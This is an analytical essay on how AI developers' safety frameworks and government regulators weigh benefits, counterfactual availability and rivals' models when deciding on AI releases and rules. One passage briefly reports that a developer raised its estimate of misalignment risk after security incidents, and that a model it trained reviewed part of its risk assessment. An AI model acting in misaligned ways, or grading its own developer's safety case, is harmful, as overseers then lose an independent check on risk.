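Admitting more organisations spreads the benefits but makes leaks more likely. If each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance per month of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% a month with ten organisations and 22% with 50. The developer should therefore admit another organisation only if the expected benefit of doing so exceeds the added risk. A small hospital may need protection as much as a large bank does but be less able to keep the model secure. It could still benefit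 if the maintainers of its software use the model and send it the fixes.

Restricted access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors, and the developer has a commercial reason to favour its largest customers. Publishing the admission criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect. The developer should say in advance what would end the restriction, such as safeguards that pass an outside test. If attackers get an equally good model elsewhere, continued restriction may mainly hurt the defenders who are still waiting for access.

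## How AI companies weigh benefits and competitors' models

AI companies make most release decisions under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Most of these limit dangerous capabilities and leave benefits out of the release standard. Anthropic's comes closest to a net-benefit test, because the company has to explain whether and why it believes its models' benefits justify their risks.

### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral limits

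The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was a safety-only rule. It set the safeguards required at each level of capability, as Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals were doing, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3 replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. In its view, if a careful company pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promotes the recommendations by setting an example, arguing for them in industry groups and with governments,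 and working on unsolved technical problems, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ widely from its own plans. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, it recommends that the industry protect model weights at roughly "SL4", a level on a RAND scale meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones and apply them to more uses. thezvi considers the current protections inadequate because they do not cover attacks by nation states.

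Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the old limits until it did. According to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *responsible scaling policy v3*, the old policy allowed for this, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He still expected some people to be upset, because it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

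The new policy therefore mainly changed the default. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it changed the rules, but it can now continue unless it decides to stop or one of a few narrow promises applies.

The timing of the change is also a reason for suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A limit gives outsiders little assurance if a company can rewrite it just as it starts to matter, though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape its limits. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants the bar for relaxing them to be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

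### What Anthropic has to explain

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It ends with a judgement about whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

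Further requirements apply if Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from rivals' models. It must then explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what good comes from keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

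The last requirement partly answers the objection that every developer can use the others as an excuse. A company that cites its rivals' behaviour must at least show that it tried to change the rules for everyone, though it can still go ahead if its efforts fail.

The policy defines a marginal risk argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a rival would hold its model back as long as Anthropic did the same, the risk from that model is avoidable, and Anthropic shouldn't count it in the baseline. Read strictly, the definition would stop two companies from each using the other's future release as an excuse for its own. But the policy doesn't explain how Anthropic would establish that a risk is unavoidable.

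Anthropic must give the extra explanations whenever its argument rests "partly" on marginal risk, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision. Anthropic decides how large a role the argument plays.

Outsiders see a redacted version of the report, and Anthropic must disclose that it made redactions. At least 200 employees see the full text. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, as the policy defines it, and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Under the policy, Anthropic asks them to assess the reasoning and the level of risk, but doesn't specifically ask them to check the claimed benefits.

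The trust can also request a review at any time. It didn't request one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

### Three promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic made three promises about how it will respond to its competitors' progress and safeguards.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
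| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

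A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. By doubling, Anthropic means two years of progress in one. If a year's progress normally makes AI training nine times as effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times as effective, rather than 18.

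In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is about acceleration. It would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic compares the speed of progress with past trends, whereas a counterfactual test would compare it with what would have happened without the tools.

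Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, but the company didn't yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A document from the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although Anthropic was uncertain about this.

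If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model soon, the first two promises could start to apply, but their other conditions will be hard to meet. The first promise requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so it doesn't apply if even one of them is careless or secretive. If Anthropic had five such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence of good safeguards at each, it would have only a 33% chance of getting that evidence for all five.

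Neither promise would require Anthropic to delay in the situation it is most likely to face, in which several companies are close together and some have weak or unknown safeguards. A race is especially dangerous in those conditions. Anthropic says the promises don't prevent it from being more cautious, and that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

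In August, Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, though the company wasn't slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

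These decisions are some evidence that Anthropic will hold back models even when no binding rule requires it. The evidence from Model 2 is weaker because, as thezvi suggests, that model may simply be specialised for internal work. Neither decision commits the company to hold back future models, when the commercial cost may be higher.

### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from each main threat as low or very low. It concluded that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do several potentially beneficial things.

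Anthropic describes three kinds of benefit. The first is putting extra effort into especially valuable uses of AI. For example, it gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its specialised research connections in the previous 28 days. The second is developing safety practices, such as filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and making them cheap enough for other companies to adopt. The third is informing governments and the public about what AI can do and how it might go wrong.

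Anthropic deliberately left out benefits that the rest of the industry would provide anyway, which is the right approach for a counterfactual test. It also argues that only a frontier company can find out how to make safety practices work without falling behind competitors. That is plausible for practices such as protecting model weights, but less so for research that universities or other companies could have done a little later.

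The report gives no overall estimate of these benefits, so nobody can subtract the harm from them. Its risk ratings don't provide that estimate either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the rating for automated research relied mainly on the staff survey described earlier.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's probability range for a new biological weapon, combined with damage ten times that of COVID-19, implies an expected loss of between $690 million and $276 billion a year. If Anthropic's models were responsible for 1% of that, their share would be between $6.9 million and $2.76 billion. If the 10,000 scientists were the only people who benefited, each would have to gain more than $690 a year for the benefits to exceed the low estimate, which is easy to believe, and more than $276,000 a year to exceed the high estimate, which is hard to believe.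 Other benefits might make up the difference, but Anthropic would have to estimate them to show that they do.

The determination also covers the company's activities as a whole, not any particular release. Suppose Anthropic's existing work does a net $10 billion of good a year, and a new model would do $1 billion more harm than good. The company would still pass the test with a total of $9 billion, although it would do more good by withholding the model. It would have to run the test separately for each major release to find this out.

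Another problem is that Anthropic counts the benefits of being at the frontier more fully than the harms. The February report acknowledges that the company may speed up AI development elsewhere, and calls this a caveat that is difficult to analyse. thezvi lists the ways this happens, according to the August report. Other developers train their models on Claude's outputs and use Claude in their own research, Anthropic's research spreads, and its success attracts investment. He adds that rivals push harder when they are behind. If Anthropic's good work depends on being at the frontier, the calculation that includes the benefits of that work should also include the harm from this acceleration.

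Anthropic reports both marginal and absolute risk. Its February report unusually defines absolute risk as the risk there would be if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This is useful for checking whether the company's behaviour would be acceptable if everyone copied it, but it doesn't measure actual risk, which could be much higher if other companies have weaker safeguards.

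### Whether a company can judge its own case

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August, even though it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent security incidents. Its list of benefits had grown and, according to thezvi, included restricting early access to Mythos Preview, refusing some uses of its models in surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting several state AI safety laws, and publishing information about its own failures.

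thezvi thinks several of these claims have merit, and he can see both sides of the argument. But he objects that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about whether its own work is good for the world. The August report did contain a second opinion on part of the risk assessment, listed in its contents by Anthropic as a review by Claude. A model that the company trained is hardly an independent judge.

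The conflict of interest has grown since then. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a release decision that changed the company's value by 1% would gain or cost its shareholders $15 billion.

The day before the sale, critics published the "MisAnthropic Statement" about the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks' newsletter, led the statement. The signatures show that many prominent people distrust Anthropic's judgement, but neither the signatures nor Anthropic provides the missing estimate of benefits.

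In its defence, Anthropic says it doesn't want to preserve its position regardless of the consequences. In February, it wrote that losing its place at the frontier would mean losing an opportunity that is hard to replicate. It also said that it might have to describe the benefits in more detail if the risks rose.

Putting less work into estimating benefits is reasonable while the risks are very low, because even modest benefits would outweigh them. But Anthropic would have to write a detailed estimate when the risks were high and it had the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. It could reduce this problem by committing now to a method for estimating benefits and having an outside reviewer check the result.

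### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework takes nearly the opposite approach to competitors. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguard requirements if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

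The difference matters most when nobody knows how good a rival's safeguards are. OpenAI's clause then leaves the strict requirements in place, because OpenAI can't confirm that the rival's safeguards are worse, whereas Anthropic's second promise doesn't apply.

Staying more protective than a careless rival is a weak safeguard by itself. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 50% and still be more protective, but five times as many dangerous requests would get through. The condition about overall risk is therefore the important one, and it would be hard to satisfy because attackers often don't know about the rival's model, can't easily switch to it, or gain from using both.

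Google DeepMind took a position closer to Anthropic's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

Counterfactual reasoning works best for security against theft. Thieves will probably target the least secure company that has the capability they want, and they don't need to steal anything if an equally capable open-weight model is available. The reasoning works less well for a company whose model is clearly ahead, because thieves can't get the same capability anywhere else. A rule based on counterfactual availability would therefore require the strongest security from the leading company.

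### Comparisons built into the thresholds

Other companies take existing technology into account when they define a dangerous capability, often without mentioning competitors. In February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. It would withhold a model that gave significant uplift towards such an attack without fully enabling it. Meta also weighs benefits for models below its critical threshold.

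The word "uniquely" creates a loophole if Meta applies it literally. If two companies each finish a model that would enable the same attack, neither model uniquely enables it, so neither company would have to stop development under this standard. Meta's separate rule about significant uplift could still prevent release, but only if Meta measured uplift against a world without the other company's model.

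Microsoft and Amazon also published frameworks in February 2025 that measure uplift against what is already available. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon's thresholds for biological weapons and hacking refer to "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. OpenAI, by contrast, defined its threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021.

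Suppose a beginner has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with the best open-weight model and a 5% chance with a new model. The new model makes success five times as likely as the 2021 tools did, but only 1.25 times as likely as the open-weight model does. Microsoft's approach gives a better estimate of how much risk one release adds, but it can allow more danger with each new open-weight model. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids that problem, but could lead the company to restrict a model that adds very little risk.

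xAI was unusually open about weighing benefits. In its framework of August 2025, it allowed for the possibility that a model's benefits could outweigh the risks found by a particular test. Its example was a model that is dangerous in the hands of hackers but helps defenders more. This is the reasoning of a net-benefit test, but xAI didn't set out how it would estimate the help to either side. Without that, a company could use the argument for almost any model with hacking skills.

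### How the frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 frameworks against principles from other safety-critical industries and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of every framework would have scored 52%. This outside review came out before version 3 of Anthropic's framework. It assessed risk management, so a high score wouldn't show that a company estimates benefits well.

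The table compares six frameworks, using the versions described above. None of the six requires a numerical estimate of benefits.

| Company and version | Do benefits count? | Do other companies' models count? | Who decides? | What must the company publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, it must explain whether they justify the risks | Yes, with extra explanations if total risk is high | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | A risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed |
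| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not in the release standard | Yes, it may relax safeguards after a rival's release | Chief executive or a delegate, though a board committee can reverse the decision | Test results for major releases, and any relaxation because of a rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Only as a general aim | Yes, some safeguards may depend on what others do | Internal safety and compliance councils | No fixed report, but it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
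| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, below the critical threshold | Yes, through the "uniquely enable" standard | Senior managers | No fixed report, but it plans to share information about its models |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Not in the release standard | Yes, including open-weight models | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Information about capabilities, tests and risk level |
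| Amazon, February 2025 | Not in the release standard | Only as part of publicly available tools | Senior managers | Information about safety tests when it launches a model |

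## How regulators count benefits and existing availability

Governments have weighed benefits against harms for decades, but usually to judge proposed rules rather than products. A regulator deciding whether to require an outside audit before a model is released, for example, would compare the world with the rule to the world without it. The harm that audits prevent counts as a benefit of the rule, and the delay to medical advances and other gains counts against it. The regulator would overrate a strict rule if it ignored the delay and underrate it if it ignored the prevented harm.

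### A regulatory impact analysis, step by step

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, a guide to regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The version in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still supports an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

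An agency assessing a rule begins with a baseline, its best estimate of how the world would look without the rule. Suppose a rule requires an audit of every frontier model, and developers release 20 a year and would have 12 of them audited anyway. The rule adds only eight audits, so the agency shouldn't count the costs or benefits of the other 12.

Under Circular A-4, the agency should also generally compare at least three options: the preferred rule, a stricter one and a more lenient one. A lenient version of the audit rule might cover only models that cross a capability threshold. Without this comparison, an agency could adopt a rule that does more good than harm even though a cheaper rule would have done more good.

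The agency next considers the effects it can put a price on. Suppose each audit costs $5 million and delays a release by a month, which loses $20 million of benefits that people can't get from substitutes. For eight releases a year, the annual cost is 8 × $25 million = $200 million. The audits also uncover faults that would have killed four people a year.

To compare those deaths with money, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million. At that value, preventing four deaths is worth $52 million, so the audit rule is still $148 million a year short of justifying its costs.

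Audits might also prevent a catastrophe, but the agency has no estimate of how much they would reduce the risk. Circular A-4 tells agencies to describe such unquantified effects and recommends a break-even analysis. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the audits must reduce its yearly probability by $148 million ÷ $1 trillion, or about 1 in 6,800, to break even. If the yearly risk without the rule is 1 in 1,000, the audits have to remove about 15% of it, which may be plausible. If it is 1 in 10,000, even audits that eliminated the risk would not break even.

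### Discounting and whose losses count

Agencies give less weight to effects that come later. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 uses discount rates of 3% and 7% a year, and the 2023 version replaced them with a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The table shows the present value of preventing a $1 trillion loss that would otherwise be certain.

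| When the loss would happen | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $906 billion | $863 billion | $713 billion |
| In 50 years | $372 billion | $228 billion | $34 billion |

The choice of discount rate is crucial for climate policy, where much of the damage is decades away. It matters less to someone who expects dangerous AI within five years, unless their main concern is the future generations that extinction would prevent. It then matters a great deal, because a rate of 7% a year gives those generations' lives almost no weight.

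Another convention may have a larger effect on AI rules. Under the 2003 version, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents and report effects on other countries separately. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if a pandemic killed people at the same rate everywhere, the main total would exclude about 96% of the deaths. It would also exclude foreigners' gains from American models, but the United States may well receive a larger share of the gains than of the deaths.

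The White House order that brought back the old circular also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify ten existing ones to eliminate. An agency might therefore give up the audit rule because it can't find ten others to remove, even if the rule's break-even analysis looks favourable.

### What the European Commission priced in the AI Act

The European Commission did an impact assessment of this kind for the AI Act in 2021. The baseline was a Europe with no specific law on AI, although revisions of older product-safety laws would continue. The Commission compared a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding rules for high-risk uses, and binding rules for all AI. It preferred binding rules for high-risk uses, with voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

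The European Commission built its cost estimate in a few steps:

- An average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and meeting the rules on data, documentation and information for users would add up to about €10,000.
- Companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which leaves €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or 4% to 5% of the development cost.
- Applied to all European AI investment in 2025, at the top forecast of €65 billion, that is about €3 billion.
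- Only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, so the rules would cost €100 million to €500 million.

Proving compliance to outside bodies would cost about another €100 million. If the law had covered all AI, the two costs together would have been roughly €4 billion to €6 billion, so the estimate depends mostly on the share of systems that count as high-risk. The Commission had to guess that share because legislators hadn't yet settled the list of high-risk systems. If that share had been 30%, meeting the rules would have cost about €900 million.

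The totals also leave out the cost of the human supervision that some systems need, because users pay for it, not suppliers. The Commission estimated this cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Over five years, a user could therefore spend €25,000 to €40,000 supervising one system, several times what the supplier spends on complying.

Figures for the benefits are much harder to find. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists lower risks to safety and fundamental rights, legal certainty for developers and more trust among customers, but gives no monetary value for any of them. A break-even analysis could at least have shown how large the benefits had to be to match the costs. If the rules cost €600 million a year and preventing a death is worth €4 million, the law would have to prevent 150 deaths a year, or achieve equivalent benefits by reducing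 discrimination and other harms.

A footnote does include one large benefit figure, the European Parliament research service's estimate that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. But this estimate compares a common framework with a patchwork of national ones, while the Commission measured its costs against a baseline without national laws, so subtracting the costs from the benefit would mix two baselines.

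The Commission considered delayed and lost innovation. It expected compliance costs to make AI projects less attractive and greater trust to increase demand for them, but didn't calculate which effect would be larger. As evidence that trust matters, it pointed to hospitals that were slow to use AI to diagnose COVID from scans because the technology was uncertified. If that is typical, certification can speed up adoption and so make up for some of the delay before release.

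The Commission's analysis compares costs and benefits, except in one hypothetical case where it applied a fixed threshold. It imagined recruitment software that would be profitable only if its developer didn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The law would keep this software off the market, and the Commission accepted the lost business because the right not to suffer discrimination comes first.

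The Commission's assessment didn't put a monetary value on the risk of a catastrophe from frontier models. It discussed death, injury and damage from AI in products and services, and the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during negotiations, after the Commission had finished its calculation.

### Disputes over the cost of the AI Act

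Critics thought the Commission's figures were far too low. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, put compliance costs at more than €10 billion a year by 2025. It also predicted that the law would cut European investment in AI by 20%, or €10.9 billion, as Tech Monitor reported. The think tank said it couldn't quantify some of the damage, such as a slower spread of digital technology.

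The Commission replied that these costs were "largely overstated". CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had helped to prepare the Commission's cost study, explained that part of the gap arose because the critics had treated whole sectors, worth €3.4 trillion, as high-risk. In education, for example, the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. CEPS also thought the critics' figure of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product was too high.

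CEPS was right about the scope of the law, though it was defending its own work. Another problem with the critics' €10.9 billion is that investors who put less money into European AI can put it into something else, so society loses only the difference between what the two investments would have produced. A fall in investment is evidence that a rule has a cost, but it doesn't measure the benefits people lose.

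The European Commission did estimate a benefit a year later, when it proposed rules on who pays for damage caused by AI. It expected the rules to raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5% to 7%. It is easier to put a monetary value on trade than on prevented injuries. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

### Pricing a rule and pricing its repeal

California's privacy regulator went further in putting a value on prevented harm. In 2024 it assessed a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It estimated the package would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The benefit it could put a dollar value on was a reduction in cybercrime, worth about $1.5 billion in the first year and about $66 billion in the tenth.

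On those figures, the package has a net cost at first and a large net benefit later, so whether it is worthwhile overall depends on whether the benefit really grows 44-fold in nine years. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the cybersecurity audits. The regulator described the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, such as less discrimination and more control for consumers, but did not estimate their monetary value. The total therefore does not show whether the AI rules are worth their cost.

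In 2025 the regulator narrowed the rules on automated decisions. The news site CalMatters reported that this cut the rules' estimated first-year cost from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The estimate counts the $691 million saved in compliance costs but leaves out the protection consumers lost, because that was never given a dollar value.

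A European proposal from November 2025 has the same gap. The Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as part of a package that also changed data and cybersecurity rules. It estimated that the package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and published a staff analysis in place of a full impact assessment. A net-benefit test would also need to count the harm to people during the extra months without the safeguards. If the Commission was right in 2021 that the rules would increase trust and demand, it should also count the demand lost because of the delay.

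None of these assessments puts a monetary value on averting an AI catastrophe, partly because most of the rules concern hiring, credit, product safety and data, where a catastrophe is unlikely. They therefore offer no tested method for estimating that value, which is the hardest part of deciding whether to release a frontier AI system.

### When a government agency uses AI itself

Some rules apply a benefit test to individual deployments. In March 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 on how US agencies should use AI that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency had to document the expected benefit, with figures if possible. If it couldn't quantify the benefit, it had to show that AI was better suited to the task than the alternatives. It also had to compare the benefits with the risks, and it was not supposed to use the system if the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the risks.

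Suppose a welfare office wants to use AI to detect fraud. The system would save $30 million a year but wrongly stop payments to 2,000 people. This might seem acceptable compared with doing nothing, but if hiring more investigators on the same budget would save $25 million and wrongly stop only 200 payments, the AI would add only $5 million more in savings and cause 1,800 more wrongful stops. The alternative changes what the AI is compared with, as a rival's model does in a release decision.

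In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the 2024 memorandum with M-25-21, which mainly aims to speed up adoption. It merged the rights and safety categories of sensitive AI into a single "high-impact" category. Agencies must still test these systems before use and write an impact assessment that covers expected benefits, possible harms and costs. M-25-21 dropped the 2024 memorandum's explicit rule for comparing benefits with risks and instead requires an official to sign to accept the risk, so someone is accountable for the decision, but outsiders have less of a standard for judging it.

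Both memoranda also allow an agency's chief AI officer to waive a requirement if following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would seriously obstruct critical work. A government-run hospital could, for instance, keep using a diagnostic system while it finishes the paperwork if switching the system off would endanger patients.

The AI Act has a similar exception, which lets national authorities allow a high-risk system onto the market before its checks are complete, for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. Otherwise, developers of high-risk systems don't have to show that their product's benefits outweigh its risks. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the law's aim as balancing innovation and the benefits of AI against safety, health and fundamental rights. Legislators did most of that balancing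 in advance, when they decided which uses to ban and which to call high-risk.

### Approving a bad drug or delaying a good one

Drug regulators have the longest experience of judging products one at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that a drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. It can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. Journalists can name the victims of the first error, but the victims of the second are harder to identify because nobody knows which of the patients who died would have lived with the drug.

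By convention, a trial is designed so that an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. Raising that limit would let more ineffective drugs through but reject fewer effective ones. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would do the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to weigh the two errors against each other.

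The best limit varied widely by disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual limit. The FDA's standard was therefore too cautious for patients with pancreatic cancer and too lenient for those with prostate cancer.

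An invented example shows why. Suppose companies test 100 drugs and half of them work. With the usual limit, the trials detect 80% of the working drugs. Missing a working drug leads to 1,000 deaths if the disease is usually fatal and 50 if it is milder. Approving a drug that doesn't work leads to 100 deaths in either case. The table shows approximately how many people would die from these errors under three limits.

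| Chance that a bad drug passes | 0.1% | 2.5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drugs approved | 0.05 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Good drugs rejected | 31 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Deaths, usually fatal disease | 30,700 | 10,100 | 2,100 |
| Deaths, milder disease | 1,500 | 630 | 1,300 |

The lenient limit is best for the fatal disease and the usual one for the milder disease. Suppose instead that the products are AI models, and that withholding a good one leads to 1,000 deaths and releasing a bad one leads to 100,000. The strictest limit then results in about 36,000 deaths, the usual one in 135,000 and the lenient one in 1.25 million. The same method therefore supports faster approval for dying cancer patients and much slower approval when a mistake could cause a disaster.

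The method can't yet set a standard for AI releases, because nobody knows how often AI safety tests pass a dangerous model. A drug trial has a known error rate because its designers choose the number of patients and assign treatments at random. A team that fails to break a model's safeguards in two weeks has some evidence that they work, but no formula converts that evidence into a 2.5% chance of error.

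The FDA also deals mostly with patients who may benefit from a risky drug and can refuse it. The potential victims of an engineered pandemic can't refuse the risk, so dying patients' tolerance for risk is weak evidence of how much a biology model's developer may impose on everyone else.

A new drug doesn't usually have to be better than the drugs already on sale to be approved. However, the FDA can approve a drug faster, and on less complete evidence, if it treats a serious condition and offers a meaningful advantage over available treatments. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in later trials, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those trials fail.

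An AI regulator could copy this by accepting more uncertainty about a model that does something useful no other model can do. But while a drug unlike any other treatment helps patients without helping criminals, a model that is uniquely good at biology may be uniquely useful to both. The models with the best claim to fast approval could therefore also be those with the highest marginal risk.

### Export controls and foreign availability

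Export control law has the most explicit test of counterfactual availability. Under long-standing US rules, the Commerce Department can find that a controlled product has "foreign availability" if buyers in the restricted country can actually get it from a non-US source, at comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. The government may then lift the control, since keeping it would only take sales away from American companies.

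Each condition rules out a weak claim that a product is already available. Suppose a Chinese company wants 50,000 advanced chips and a foreign manufacturer can supply 500 comparable ones a year. American controls still deny the company almost all the chips it wants, so the foreign supply wouldn't count. A chip that has been advertised but never delivered wouldn't count either. AI developers who say that their model's capabilities are "already available" could apply the same conditions, but quantity matters less for open-weight models because anyone can copy the files. The hardware needed to run the model may still be scarce.

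The rules also treat other suppliers' behaviour as something the government can change. The president can keep a control in place for national security reasons while trying to persuade the supplying country to stop. Similarly, a developer that cites a rival's future release could be required to first try to persuade the rival to hold back. Anthropic's policy has a weaker version of this requirement, under which the company must explain what it has done to encourage regulation.

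In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration applied an availability test to AI models. Its rule on AI diffusion required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models because the Commerce Department reasoned that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing weights were greater than the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting their export would achieve little if foreigners could download a better one.

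This exemption would have weakened the control with every strong open-weight release, including releases by foreign companies. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a capability measure, so the rule covers closed models above 60. If a Chinese developer publishes a model that scores 75, the rule no longer covers closed American models that score between 60 and 75. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid useless controls, but it does nothing to limit total risk, which the Chinese release has raised. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody found out how well the comparison would work in practice.

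China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. Open-source exports that still need a licence would go through a simpler procedure. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but does not apply when foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

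The Chinese exemption is narrower than the American one in one respect, because it covers only technology that has itself been published, whereas the diffusion rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than a published one. Exporters would find the Chinese version easier to apply, since checking whether a paper is public is simpler than comparing two models' abilities. But either rule gives developers who dislike the controls a reason to publish, which they can't undo.

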